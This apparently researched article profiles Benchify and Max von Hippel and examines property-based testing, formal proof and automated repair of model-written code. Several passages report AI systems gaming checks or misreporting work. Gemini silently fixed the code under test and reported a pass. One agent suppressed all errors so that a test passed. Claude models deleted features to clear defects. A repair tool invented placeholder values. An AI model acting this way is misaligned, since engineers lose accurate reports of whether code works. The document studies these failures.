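# Max von Hippel and Benchify on testing and repairing AI-generated code

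## Who is Max von Hippel, and what has Benchify built?

Max von Hippel is a computer scientist who specialises in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for stating what software should do and checking that it does. In 2024 he and Juan Castaño founded Benchify, a startup in San Francisco, and von Hippel became its chief technology officer. Benchify began with a tool that tested programmers' code. In 2025 it switched to repairing code that language models had written, and by early 2026 it was selling software that checks health-care payments against the underlying contracts. Von Hippel also writes about how to check the work of AI systems, mostly arguing for machine-checked proof.

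On his personal site, von Hippel lists a degree in pure mathematics from the University of Arizona, a doctorate from Northeastern University in Boston, and internships at NASA, the US Department of Defense and the formal-methods firm Galois. Cristina Nita-Rotaru supervised his doctorate, which he finished while running Benchify. His dissertation is dated 4 November 2025, more than a year after the company launched.

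### The doctoral work

A network protocol is the set of rules that computers follow when they exchange messages. Engineers usually define these rules in prose documents with informal diagrams, and for many protocols nobody has defined correctness mathematically. Von Hippel's dissertation, *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025), provides mathematical definitions of correctness for several protocols that the Internet depends on, and models of those protocols that can be checked against the definitions.

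One chapter concerns Karn's Algorithm, in wide use since 1987, which measures the time between sending a message and receiving its acknowledgement. If the sender sends a message twice, it cannot tell which copy was acknowledged, so the algorithm discards that measurement. With Kenneth McMillan, Nita-Rotaru and Lenore Zuck, von Hippel proved that the remaining measurements are real round-trip times, although one cannot always tell which packet they belong to. He then modelled the standard formula that turns these measurements into a timeout, the time a sender waits before it assumes a message was lost and sends it again. He found an edge case in which a sender times out infinitely often on a perfectly stable network. Sending packets and observing the results could not have settled this, because any such test covers only finitely many timeouts.

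Von Hippel did this work in interactive theorem provers, programs in which a person and a computer write a proof together. The software accepts a step only if it follows from the ones before. He used Ivy, which is built for protocols, and several versions of ACL2, which handles statements about recursive functions.

The other half of the dissertation is about attacks. Korg, an open-source tool that von Hippel and his co-authors built, takes a model of the protocol, a property that the protocol satisfies when nobody interferes, and a description of where the attacker sits and what it can do. A model checker (a program that checks all the runs of a small, finite model) then searches for an attack, which is a run in which the attacker makes the property fail. Von Hippel proved the method sound and complete for the class of attackers it covers, so if Korg finds no attack, no attacker in that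 class can make the property fail in the model.

The best demonstration involves SCTP, a newer alternative to TCP, the Internet's main protocol for reliable delivery. The Linux developers had misread an ambiguity in the document that defines SCTP, which created a denial-of-service vulnerability. Korg found the vulnerability in a model without the patch and showed that the patch fixed it. Von Hippel and his colleagues also identified two other ambiguities, each of which could open the protocol to attack if an implementer misread it. The chair of the SCTP committee confirmed both, and the work led to a published erratum.

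All of these results are about models, which von Hippel built by closely reading the protocol documents. They apply to a running program only as far as the program matches the model.

### Tests, properties, specifications and proofs

Benchify's products and von Hippel's later essays rest on a few terms that a small example can fix. Suppose a programmer, or a language model, has to write a function that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order, and produces this Python:

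```python
def sort_list(items):
    return sorted(set(items))
```

The function is wrong. Python's `set` throws away repeated values, so `[2, 2, 1]` comes back as `[1, 2]`.

A **unit test** checks that the code gives one expected output for one chosen input, for example that `[3, 1, 2]` gives `[1, 2, 3]`. This test passes, but it shows only that the function works on `[3, 1, 2]`. More unit tests would help only if one of them contained a repeated value. Benchify's *From TDD to Lightweight FM* (2025), an essay on testing AI-written code, points out that the engineer who writes the tests is typically the one who wrote the code, and brings the same assumptions to both. Someone who forgot about repeated values while writing the function will probably forget them again while choosing the test.

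A **property** is a statement that should hold for every valid input, such as "the output is in ascending order." If the output is $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, this means $y_i \le y_{i+1}$ for every $i$ below $n$. It can be checked without working out the right answer in advance. The faulty function satisfies this property, as would a function that always returned an empty list. Both fail a second property, that every value must occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Given `[2, 2]`, the faulty function returns only one 2. An input that breaks a property is a **counterexample**.

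Together, the two properties form a **specification**, a precise statement of what the program is meant to do. For sorting numbers, this specification is complete, because for any input exactly one list satisfies both. Very little commercial software has a specification this complete, or any written specification at all.

Given a specification, a computer can look for counterexamples by itself. Property-based testing runs the code on many generated inputs and checks the properties each time. A few dozen random lists of small numbers would almost certainly expose the bug in `sort_list`. Passing is evidence only about the lists tried. A function that failed only on lists of more than a million elements would probably pass, because few generators produce lists that long. Von Hippel's dissertation and Benchify's essay both class such techniques as **lightweight formal methods**, which check code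 against a specification automatically, without a full proof.

A **machine-checked proof** covers every list. Insertion sort, for example, builds its result by putting one element at a time into a list that is already in order. An empty list is in order. If a list is in order, placing a new element just before the first larger one (or at the end, if there is none) keeps it in order and adds exactly that element. By induction, the finished list satisfies both properties, whatever its length. A theorem prover such as Lean or ACL2 checks each step of this argument, including those a human reader would accept without checking.

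In *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests*, a Stanford group that includes Chuyue Sun, Clark Barrett and Sanmi Koyejo likewise argues that the finite test suites used to rank AI models cannot distinguish correct code from code that is merely plausible. But a proof shows only that code meets its specification. If the specification for sorting required only that the output be in order, a theorem prover would accept a valid proof that `sort_list` meets it.

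### From a student project to code review

Von Hippel and Castaño met in 2015 as first-year roommates at Dartmouth College. *This tool finds errors in code and suggests how to fix them*, Posner's 2024 profile published by Northeastern, traces Benchify to Castaño's business degree at MIT, which began in 2022. The two interviewed dozens of engineers and project managers, and heard that engineers hated writing unit tests and that their testing did not reliably find problems.

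Von Hippel told Posner that formal methods were far too hard even for people with computer science degrees. Benchify wanted to solve the problem of "making existing formal methods available to normal software engineers", not to invent better methods. Ideally, engineers would never have to hear the words "formal methods", and anyone who could read a Python unit test could read the result and judge whether it applied. This is a claim about usability, so the first product should be judged by whether ordinary engineers got correct and useful answers from known techniques.

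The venture capital firm NFX invested in Benchify in April 2024, and the startup incubator Y Combinator invested in May, for a total of more than half a million dollars. By then a beta version was available, which worked only on isolated Python functions and suited back-end engineers, who write the parts of a program that users do not see. Anyone could analyse five functions a day for free, and paying customers had no limit. The founders planned to add JavaScript, Java and C#.

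During Y Combinator's Summer 2024 batch, Benchify turned its tool into a code reviewer. In its launch post, the company offered to run a programmer's proposed change on thousands of generated inputs and report any counterexamples in a comment on the change. Under the heading "Does it work?", it cited the use of such techniques in chip design and rocket engineering but gave no measurements of its own tool. By September 2024, Benchify had also released a Python package with the tagline "Formal code intelligence".

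### The move to repair

Benchify still described itself as a code review platform on 19 March 2025, when it published its essay on lightweight formal methods. By June 2025 its TypeScript library for developers contained a function named "fixer", so the company probably shifted from reviewing code to repairing it that spring. Benchify explained in a second launch post that it changed direction because language models wrote the test harnesses (the code that sets up, runs and judges the tests), and these were so unreliable that they kept breaking the reviewer. Conversations with customers had also convinced the founders that faulty generated code was the more pressing problem.

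The new customers were companies whose products generate code that no human reads before it runs, such as services that build an app from a written request. Benchify's software sat between the language model and the sandbox, the isolated environment where the code runs. It corrected common errors with a library of predefined repair strategies instead of prompting a model to try again.

Benchify kept changing its pitch. A copy of its home page from 24 October 2025, *Fix Generated Code on the Fly*, led with repair. A copy from four days later, *Sandboxes that Just Work*, led with a complete environment for running generated code and listed repair as one module among several. A product page for repair alone, *Code that compiles. Every time*, was online in December 2025.

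### Health-care contracts and "autoformalization"

By February 2026 Benchify was instead selling a way to turn contract terms into rules that a computer can apply. Benchify's *Manufacturer Use Case* is aimed at drug makers, who pay rebates under contracts with many conditions. Its example is a clause granting a rebate of 23 percent of the list price when a drug's market share is at least 85 percent and the drug keeps a certain place on the insurer's list of covered medicines. The clause excludes claims under a federal discount programme. Benchify turns it into a rule with one line for each condition, and a computer applies the rule to every claim.

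On his personal site and in his letter *Proofs, Not Prayers* (2026), von Hippel calls Benchify "an autoformalization startup". Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check or execute. Researchers mostly use the word for mathematics, as von Hippel does in his essay *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* (2026), where he says that many of the problem statements in BuddenBench, his collection of open mathematical problems, are "autoformalized in Lean". Benchify translates contracts instead.

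Benchify's *Claims Audit*, online in June 2026, shows the translation at work on a clause that raises a hospital's rates by 3 percent every January. The clause becomes a short function that computes the rate due on the date of a claim and checks that the insurer paid at least that much. In the sample finding, a rate of $1,752.65 rises to $1,805.23, the insurer paid $1,487.00, and the hospital is therefore short by $318.23. (The sample does not quite hang together. It blames the insurer for using the previous year's rate, but by its own arithmetic that rate was $1,752.65, which would leave a gap of only $52.58. It looks like an invented illustration, not a customer's claim.)

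In the terms above, "the insurer paid at least the contract rate" is a property, and an underpaid claim is a counterexample. The code reviewer generated its own inputs, but this software checks a customer's real claims. Benchify advertises the method as deterministic and free of hallucinations. That is a fair description of running a rule, since the same claim gets the same answer every time, but not of translating the contract into rules. If the software misreads a clause, every claim under that clause gets the same wrong answer.

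### What Benchify sells now

As of mid-2026, Benchify's product is contract checking for health care. Its June home page, *Know what you're owed. Prove it*, offers hospitals, health systems, insurers and health plan sponsors a way to find underpayments, explain denied claims and predict denials before a claim is submitted. "Prove" here means tracing each finding to a clause in the contract, and the page doesn't mention a theorem prover. A July copy of the company's Y Combinator listing, *Benchify*, has the tagline "Executable healthcare contracts" and still names both founders. In April the listing was out of date and still advertised instant repair of generated code, giving the team size as four.

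The June home page does not mention code repair, and the page from December 2025 is the latest evidence that Benchify was selling it. The software library for code repair was still available to download in May 2026, but according to Socket's *benchify*, an entry in a security company's catalogue of software packages, it was last updated on 16 November 2025. The library only sends code to Benchify's servers and collects the result, so its presence in a catalogue does not show that the service still works. Benchify has probably stopped selling code repair, though some earlier customers may still have access.

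## How does property-based testing check code that a language model wrote?

Benchify's code reviewer worked out what a function was supposed to do, then searched for an input on which the function did something else. This works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the function. But a language model also wrote Benchify's test harness, so the harness could be as faulty as the code it tested.

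### The 2024 reviewer, step by step

In its launch post, Benchify described five steps. The faulty `sort_list` from earlier, which loses repeated values, can serve as the code under review.

1. Infer the properties. The tool wrote a "logical blueprint" of how the code was intended to behave. For `sort_list`, a good blueprint would contain both sorting properties, order and matching counts. The tool had to guess them.
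2. Generate inputs. The tool ran the code on thousands of "strategically generated" inputs. Benchify did not publish its strategy. Generators of this kind usually mix random values with ones that often cause trouble, such as zero or an empty list.
3. Shrink the failure. Suppose `[7, 3, 9, 3, 1]` breaks a property. The software deletes an element or lowers a number, runs the code again, and keeps the change if the code still fails. Deleting 7, 9 and 1 leaves `[3, 3]`, and lowering both numbers together gives `[0, 0]`. Deleting either zero would leave a list that the function sorts correctly, so the search stops there.
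4. Write a unit test. The tool turned the counterexample into an ordinary test, here that `[0, 0]` gives `[0, 0]`. The two sorting properties happen to determine the right answer. Many properties don't. If a function gives one distance from A to B and another from B to A, at least one is wrong, but nothing tells us which, so the unit test can only require that they agree.
5. Propose a patch and retest it. Any patch had to go through the same tests as the original code. The launch post listed patches as "coming soon", although the beta that Posner described earlier that year already suggested changes to a line of code, and stayed silent when a change would not help.

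A patch that is wrong in a way the blueprint does not cover will still pass retesting.

### How often a fault slips through

Suppose a fault affects a fraction $p$ of the inputs that the generator draws. Each test misses it with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Hypothesis, the main Python library for property-based testing, tries 100 inputs by default (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, 2026). A fault that affects one input in 100 goes undetected 37 percent of the time with 100 tests, and about 0.004 percent of the time with 1,000. A fault that affects one input in 100,000 goes undetected 99 percent of the time with 1,000 tests, and 90 percent of the time with 10,000. A 95 percent chance of catching a rare fault requires about $3/p$ tests, where $p$ is the fraction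 of inputs it affects, so the second fault requires about 300,000.

The fraction $p$ depends on the generator as much as on the code, so even thousands of tests mean little unless we know how the tool chose them. In the `sort_list` example, if the generator draws lists of five whole numbers from 1 to 10, about 70 percent of the lists contain a repeat, and the chance that ten tests all miss the bug is about 1 in 160,000. If the numbers run from 1 to a million, only about one list in 100,000 does, and a thousand tests will almost certainly miss the bug.

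### Expected values and the distance from Berlin to Paris

In a March 2025 essay, Benchify gave its main argument for using properties. To write a unit test, a model has to state the code's correct output. A model that only produces text cannot calculate this output, so it has to guess. Benchify reasoned that if the guess were reliable, nobody would need the code, because they could ask the model for the output instead. A property does not include a specific expected output, so the model does not have to guess one.

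The essay's example is the haversine formula, which gives the distance between two points on a sphere with latitudes $\varphi_1, \varphi_2$ and longitudes $\lambda_1, \lambda_2$:

$$d = 2R \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\varphi_2-\varphi_1}{2} + \cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\,\sin^2\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{2}}$$

Here $R$ is the radius of the sphere. Cursor, an AI code editor, wrote a unit test that accepts any distance from Berlin to Paris within 1 km of 878.84 km. Benchify says the test is wrong because the correct distance is 877.5 km.

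Whether the test is wrong depends on $R$. For the coordinates in the test, the formula gives a distance of $0.13773R$. With the Earth's mean radius, 6,371 km, the distance is 877.46 km and a correct function fails the test. With the radius at the equator, 6,378 km, it is 878.43 km and the function passes. Either radius is defensible because the Earth is not quite a sphere, and the example doesn't specify which to use. The model probably did guess, since 878.84 km corresponds to a radius of 6,381 km, which is neither standard value, but the missing specification did as much harm here as the guess.

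Benchify proposed two properties instead: the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and the distance from A to itself is zero. Both have the advantage of holding for any radius, but they are very weak, because a function that always returns 0 passes both.

A function with a much more likely bug also satisfies both properties for every pair of places. Python's sine and cosine work in radians, and programmers often forget to convert from degrees. Without the conversion, the formula puts Berlin about 15,600 km from Paris. It treats Berlin's latitude of 52.52 degrees as 52.52 radians, which is a valid angle but the wrong one. The function therefore computes a true distance between two wrong points on the sphere, and that distance is the same in both directions.

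A third property is that adding 360° to a longitude should not change the distance, because it leads back to the same place (the test has to tolerate tiny rounding errors). Adding 360 to Berlin's longitude changes the unconverted function's answer from about 15,616 km to about 16,615 km, so the test catches the error. The function that always returns 0 still passes. We could rule that out by requiring different places to be more than zero apart, but a function that returned half the true distance would satisfy all four properties. Properties therefore reduce the need for expected values, but a test still needs at least one known distance to fix the scale, such as pole to pole, which is $\pi R$, or about 20,015 km for the mean radius.

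*Beyond Superficial Tests* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PROBE, a system that automates this search for loopholes. One model writes a property, and another tries to write an incorrect program that satisfies it. If the second model succeeds, the first has to strengthen the property. The researchers planted small faults in 256 Python functions and counted how many the tests caught. Models working alone caught 68 to 72 percent, and PROBE caught 77 to 78 percent. In a manual check, 95 percent of PROBE's properties were correct, against 65 percent for a model alone. Weak and mistaken properties are common when a model gets only one attempt, which is a problem for any reviewer that relies on an inferred blueprint.

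### Which of the essay's claims have aged

Coding agents now run code, so Benchify's claim that a model has "no way of performing this calculation" and will get the test wrong every time no longer describes how models work. The claim was too strong even for Benchify's own example. In *CodeMidas* (2026), an agent runs a trusted copy of a program and uses its outputs as the expected values. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) treats printing a program's values as a routine part of the tests that agents write. An agent that needs the distance from Berlin to Paris can calculate it in a few lines of Python.

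Language models still sometimes write unit tests with wrong expected values. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 623 of 14,320 model-written unit tests, or about 4 percent, failed for this reason.

An expected value must come from somewhere other than the code under test, and this is the part of the argument that has held up. If an agent runs the faulty `sort_list` on `[2, 2, 1]` and records `[1, 2]` as the expected answer, its test will pass on the buggy code and fail once someone fixes it. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) calls such tests "misguided." *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which generating tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults the tests detected from 25 percent to about 14 percent.

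Properties can be wrong in the same way. A model that reads `sorted(set(items))` could reasonably conclude that the programmer wanted to remove duplicates, and write the property that every value occurs once in the output. The reviewer would then run thousands of tests and find nothing wrong. The essay does not discuss this possibility, although Benchify's reviewer had to infer the engineer's intention, often with the code as its main evidence.

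### Why the reviewer kept breaking

Benchify blamed the reviewer's failure on its model-written test harnesses. It gave no failure rates or examples, so outsiders cannot tell how often the harnesses failed or which models wrote them. Harnesses are generally hard to write because they have to load the code, build valid inputs, run the check, and distinguish a fault in the code from a fault in the harness.

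The sample property test in Benchify's essay can raise a false alarm about correct code. The test accepts any pair of Python floating-point numbers as a location, including NaN ("not a number"), a special value that does not equal itself. If a generator goes by the declared types and draws a NaN, a correct distance function returns NaN in both directions, the two results count as unequal, and the engineer reads that "the Haversine distance is not symmetric". To avoid this, the harness has to limit latitude to ordinary numbers between −90 and 90.

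The opposite mistake is to miss a real bug. Von Hippel recalls giving an early version of Gemini, Google's language model, a deliberately flawed insertion sort and asking for a property-based test. Gemini wrote the test, but it also corrected the sorting function, ran the test on the corrected version instead of the original, and reported a pass. An engineer who saw only that result would have no reason to suspect a problem. A harness that loads the original file and doesn't let the model change it would prevent this particular error.

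### Studies of model-written property tests

Other researchers have since measured how well models do this work. The experiment closest to Benchify's idea is *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, by Holloway, Wang and colleagues, because models wrote both the programs and the properties. The team collected solutions that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote for two standard sets of short programming problems, and kept those that passed the unit tests. Between 2.8 and 15.3 percent of these failed a model-written property test. On one of the problem sets, 3.6 to 7.4 percent of the programs that had also passed a hidden test suite still failed a property test.

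The team had different models write the properties and found that the result did not come from models testing their own code leniently or harshly. A failure can mean that the program, the property, or the benchmark is wrong. When the team audited failures by hand, 26 percent exposed real bugs in the benchmark's reference solutions. This is good evidence that property tests catch errors that unit tests miss, at least in short programs with a written problem statement, which Benchify's customers often lacked.

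Models have also become much better at writing the tests. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), the best model, GPT-4, wrote correct tests for 21 percent of the properties that the researchers could extract from the documentation of 40 Python functions. For *PBT-Bench*, a harder task, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger. An agent had to read the documentation and write properties and generators that exposed the bugs. A bug counted as found only if a test failed with the bug present and passed with it removed.

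When told to use property-based testing, models found between 42.1 percent (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 83.4 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the bugs. The more advanced Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2 percent. Without that instruction, the models wrote ordinary tests with inputs they chose, and Opus found only 39.3 percent, mostly because it stopped after exposing one bug. The instruction also asked for tests covering the whole documentation, which probably explains most of Opus's gain. Two weaker models did slightly worse with property tests than without.

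In a sample of failures with ordinary tests, 59 percent involved a wrong expected value, as Benchify's essay would predict. With property tests, the main problem was the generator. In 31 percent of sampled failures, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard exactly the inputs that triggered the bug, and in another 31 percent it had chosen a range of values that excluded them. In both cases $p$ is zero, so running more tests would not help.

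PBT-Bench measures how many bugs a model finds, but engineers also care how many of its reports are real. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that read Python code, proposed properties, ran the tests and reconsidered each failure before reporting it. The agent produced 984 bug reports on 933 modules from 100 packages. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn from the 80 percent that a model had rated highest. They judged 56 percent to be valid bugs and 32 percent to be worth reporting to the maintainers. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid reports in that group could be anywhere from 42 to 70 percent. Of the 21 reports with top marks in a stricter automatic ranking, 18 were valid. The run cost $5,474, or about $10 for each valid bug.

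The team reported five bugs, and maintainers merged patches for three. One was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that should return only positive random numbers sometimes returned negative ones. A follow-up post, *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, says that the agent's fix for this bug was incorrect and the researchers had to write another. The post also describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed every error. The agent found this problem itself and removed the wrapper, and the test then exposed a bug. The Hypothesis project has since released the agent as a command for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so programmers can now get much of what Benchify's reviewer offered inside a general coding agent.

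A small trial by von Hippel in January 2026 was less successful. Claude looked for security holes in a few command-line programs and tested its own findings, but every vulnerability it reported proved false on inspection. Models have improved a great deal since, and Anthropic now describes Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 as strong at building complete working exploits by themselves.

False alarms remain common in property testing even with newer models. Naziri and colleagues ran the Maaz team's agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler Clang. The researchers wrote three harnesses for cases where a test could not call the program directly from Python, each in about half an hour with a model's help. The agent wrote the properties and generators. The finished tests produced 627 distinct failures. Two of the researchers examined 30 of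 these and found that 9 were real bugs.

In a separate search for bugs to report, a model first discarded candidates it classified as false alarms, and the researchers then read and reproduced each remaining one before reporting it. Of the 180 bugs they reported, maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and the rest were awaiting a decision. Outsiders had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes or similar breakdowns. The others were wrong results, which a tool can detect only if it has some description of the right result to check against. Naziri and colleagues thus show that a current model can find many real bugs this way when people supply a working harness and check its findings. Benchify's reviewer had to write its own harnesses with the models of 2024, and it posted its findings directly to the programmer.

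## How did Benchify repair broken code, and what did a repair guarantee?

Benchify repaired code with a library of fixed correction rules and kept a change only if it reduced the number of detectable errors. At best, a repair guaranteed that the code would build and run. The service never received a description of what the code was for, so it could not check whether the repaired program worked as intended.

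### Between the model and the sandbox

When an app-building website runs files that a model wrote with a missing bracket, the user sees an error screen. The website can send the error message back to the model, but each retry takes time and costs money, and some errors remain after many retries.

Benchify's service took the files before they reached the sandbox and returned corrected ones. The sample call in Benchify's software library contains only file names and contents, with no tests and no statement of what the program should do. One of the sample files imports a link component from `next/navigation/link`, which doesn't exist; the correct path is `next/link`.

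Benchify's launch post, *Instant self-healing codegen*, lists the faults the service targeted. Some are ordinary, such as missing brackets, imports of packages that aren't there, mismatched types and broken styling. Others are peculiar to language models, which may leave a stray request to another tool in the middle of the code, apply an edit in the wrong place, or write "rest of code goes here" instead of the code. Placeholders are probably the hardest of these to repair. The comment is valid code, so deleting it fixes nothing, and a tool that has only the current files must write the missing code from scratch.

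Imports and types were sensible targets. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found that missing imports and incompatible parameter types were the two main kinds of compilation error in model-written C, C++, Java and Rust, followed by undeclared variables. The mix varied a lot by language, with missing imports making up 56.6 percent of the errors in C++ and 8.1 percent in Java. The study did not cover TypeScript, the language of most of Benchify's examples.

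### The repair loop

In the repair loop described in the launch post, static analysis finds errors by examining the code without running it. The software sends each error to the strategies written for that kind of error, and each strategy proposes a changed program. The software then runs the analysis on every candidate and replaces the original with the best one if it is a "strict improvement". The loop repeats because fixing one error can expose another.

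Benchify did not say how it measured improvement. The simplest reading is a count. Let $E(P)$ be the number of errors that the analysis finds in program $P$, and let $P^*$ be the candidate with the fewest errors. The software accepts $P^*$ only if

$$E(P^*) < E(P).$$

This rule guarantees that the loop stops, since every accepted repair lowers the error count by at least one and the count can't go below zero. It doesn't quite guarantee the "zero regressions" that Benchify later advertised on its product page, because a change that removes two errors and introduces one also lowers the count.

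A plain error count can also reject a good repair. Suppose a missing bracket stops the analysis before it reaches two undefined variables, leaving a count of one. Adding the bracket exposes the variables and raises the count to two, so the rule rejects the repair. To avoid this, the software needs a parser that continues past a fault, or a rule that ranks bracket errors above the rest. Benchify mentioned "incremental parsing" as its way of handling faults that hide other faults, but gave no details.

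The biggest weakness is that deleting code also lowers the error count. The line `if(count > 0 { console.log(count); }` is missing a closing parenthesis and uses `count`, which is never defined. Adding the parenthesis removes only the first error, but deleting the line removes both, so a rule that picks the candidate with the fewest errors would select the deletion. This line only prints a number for the programmer, but the rule would make the same choice for a line with the same errors that saved the user's work. Replacing a faulty function with an empty one also lowers the error count.

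Benchify could have prevented much of this by restricting deletion to obvious rubbish, such as stray tool requests. It did not publish its repair strategies, so outsiders can't tell whether it restricted deletion this way.

AI agents do delete code to get rid of errors. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects and asked three Claude models to review and fix each change five times. The largest, Claude Fable 5.1, removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs. Fable eliminated the defect 80 percent of the time, but only 45 percent of the time did it also keep the feature's files with code in them.

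Wynter also gave the models findings from a commercial checker that her company sells. Fable never deleted the feature when the checker reported deleted files as a fault, but it did so in 17 runs when that report was switched off. In some Python repairs, though, the agent kept the file and deleted a validation step inside it, which the checker did not cover.

### "Hello User!"

Benchify's home page from 24 October 2025 shows a small web component before and after repair. The broken version builds a greeting from a variable called `name`, which the component never defines, and contains the faulty `if` line above. The repaired version has the missing bracket, an import, and these two new lines:

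```javascript
const name = "User";
const count = 1;
```

The component now builds, but it greets everyone as "User", which is almost certainly not what the programmer meant. The file is called `UserProfile.tsx`, so the name was probably supposed to come from the logged-in user's profile, and the count from elsewhere in the app. Because `count` is fixed at 1, the test `count > 0` is always true and has no effect.

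The repair may have made things worse, because "Hello User!" looks like a working page, while an error screen at least shows that the name is missing. The service could hardly have written a better repair, since the component doesn't specify where the name should come from. But a more cautious tool would have reported the missing value instead of making one up.

Benchify's 2024 reviewer could in principle have caught this, because it tested patches against its blueprint. A reasonable blueprint would include the property that the greeting contains the user's name, and a user called Ana is a counterexample. The repair service had no such property to check. It would also have left a TypeScript version of `sort_list` unchanged, because that function builds and runs without raising an error, and the acceptance rule permits no change when $E(P)$ is already zero.

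Benchify said in a job advertisement that it made sure generated code "always builds" today and would add correctness and security "tomorrow".

How much this leaves out depends on the kind of code. In *Automated Repair of Programs from Large Language Models*, Fan, Gao and colleagues classified 335 wrong answers that Codex, an early code-writing model, gave to programming-contest problems. Syntax errors accounted for 11 percent and wrong algorithms for 57 percent. Simple pattern matching could fix the 23 programs that had a missing or extra bracket at the end, but existing repair tools fixed only a few of the other faults. A web page has fewer algorithms to get wrong and more imports, so a larger share of the errors in Benchify's customers' code was probably of the kind it could repair.

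### Analysing the code or running it

Benchify gave conflicting accounts of how it checked a repair. Its launch post is mostly about static analysis but briefly mentions an "execution engine". Its home page from 28 October 2025 advertises "Static Code Fixing", with errors removed before the code runs. The product page online in December instead describes "runtime analysis, not static linting", in which Benchify runs the code, finds the failure, generates a fix, and runs the code again to confirm the fix. Further down, the same page attributes the fixes to "rule-based pattern matching" and static analysis. The service may have used both static and runtime analysis, or changed over time.

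Static analysis can check code that a particular run never reaches. For example, the function `toggleMenu` in the home page's component uses an undefined name, but nothing calls the function, so running the component would not reveal the fault. A clean result from static analysis means that the analyser found no error of the kinds it checks for.

Running the code catches failures that an analyser overlooks, but only on the path that the run takes. The product page has a good example, a JavaScript function that adds up the prices in a shopping basket. Among other faults it lacks a closing bracket, which could go in either of two places:

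```javascript
items.map(item => item.price).reduce((a, b) => a + b, 0)
items.map(item => item.price.reduce((a, b) => a + b, 0))
```

The first version collects the prices and adds them. The second tries to add up each price separately, and crashes because a single number is not a list. Both are valid JavaScript, and without type information a static analyser can't tell which is correct. Loading the file doesn't expose the crash, because that defines the function without calling it. The crash occurs only when the function is called with at least one item in the basket. Benchify's page shows the right version but not how the software chose it, or what inputs the software used when it ran customers' code.

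If the second run had used good inputs, it would have shown that the program no longer crashed on them, but not that the total was right.

### The advertised figures

The October home page compares Benchify with "GPT/Claude" on three measures: 1 second per fix against 30 or more, $0.02 against $0.20 or more, and 95 percent of fixes succeeding against 65 percent. These are the company's own figures. The page names no dataset, model version or method, and does not define success.

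Benchify's other pages don't supply the missing details. *See What Your Codegen is Actually Doing* repeats the 95 percent figure without explanation. A repair by a model costs $0.10 to $0.50 per attempt according to the product page and $0.32 according to *Give your agent superpowers*. The latter also includes an example run that takes 28.2 seconds according to one line and 3 minutes according to another, so at least some of the numbers are not real measurements.

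The claims about speed and cost are still plausible, because applying a fixed rule and parsing a few files again takes far less computing than having a model read the code and write an answer.

The success rates are harder to believe as a general comparison. If Benchify tested the service on the kinds of fault its rules covered, a 95 percent success rate is unsurprising and is weak evidence about other faults. The comparison also depends on how many attempts the models had. If each attempt succeeded 65 percent of the time, independently of the others, two attempts would fix 88 percent of faults and three would fix 96 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model often repeats the same mistake, but even one retry would probably narrow the gap. Three attempts would still cost far more than $0.02.

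### Are models "terrible" at fixing their mistakes?

The same home page says models are "terrible at fixing" their coding mistakes. Benchify's own figure of 65 percent hardly supports that. For the faults the service targeted, the claim was too strong in October 2025 and is wrong now.

Two months before that page, *Bridging Solidity Evolution Gaps* (2025) reported that GPT-4o fixed 96 percent of syntax errors and 92 percent of type errors in programs that had stopped compiling after changes to Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi, 2026), 16 models wrote C programs and received the compiler's error messages, with up to five attempts. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5 to 79 percentage points. The researchers did not test whether the programs worked, so their standard of success was roughly the same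 as Benchify's.

Models are worse at repairing code that runs but gives the wrong answer. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) had seven models attempt short Python problems and returned the error message after each failure. On one of the two problem sets, the models repaired about 77 percent of undefined names, 66 percent of syntax errors and 45 percent of wrong outputs. Most of the gains came in the first two rounds of repair. The 66 percent is close to Benchify's 65, so Benchify's figure may have been fair for the smaller models of the time. Fixing build errors also doesn't show that a program is correct. In *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), the model Codestral fixed many unused-import errors in its Go programs, but some of those programs still had logical errors.

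Finding the fault is much of the difficulty in repairing code. In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) asked four older models whether C programs were correct. One model approved nearly all of them and another rejected nearly all. But when given a failed test, the best model repaired 59 percent of the incorrect programs, and when given reports from a static analyser, models repaired up to 89 percent of the security faults.

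Wynter found the same pattern in much newer models. When the defect was visible in the code, such as a function that was renamed while old calls to it remained, the three models working alone and without a compiler repaired it in 44 of 45 runs. They did far worse when the defect broke a project rule that the code did not reveal. Across all defects, the checker's findings raised the share of repairs that compiled and kept the feature from 26 to 69 percent for the smallest model, and from 45 to 93 percent for the largest.

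A poor error report can make a model's repairs worse. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, the checker reported only one of four broken calls, and the smallest model usually fixed that one and stopped. Without the checker, it had fixed all four every time. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025), an account of industrial experience, describes an analyser that flagged unsafe data without clearly explaining where the data came from. The models could not make good use of the warning because the repair belonged at the source.

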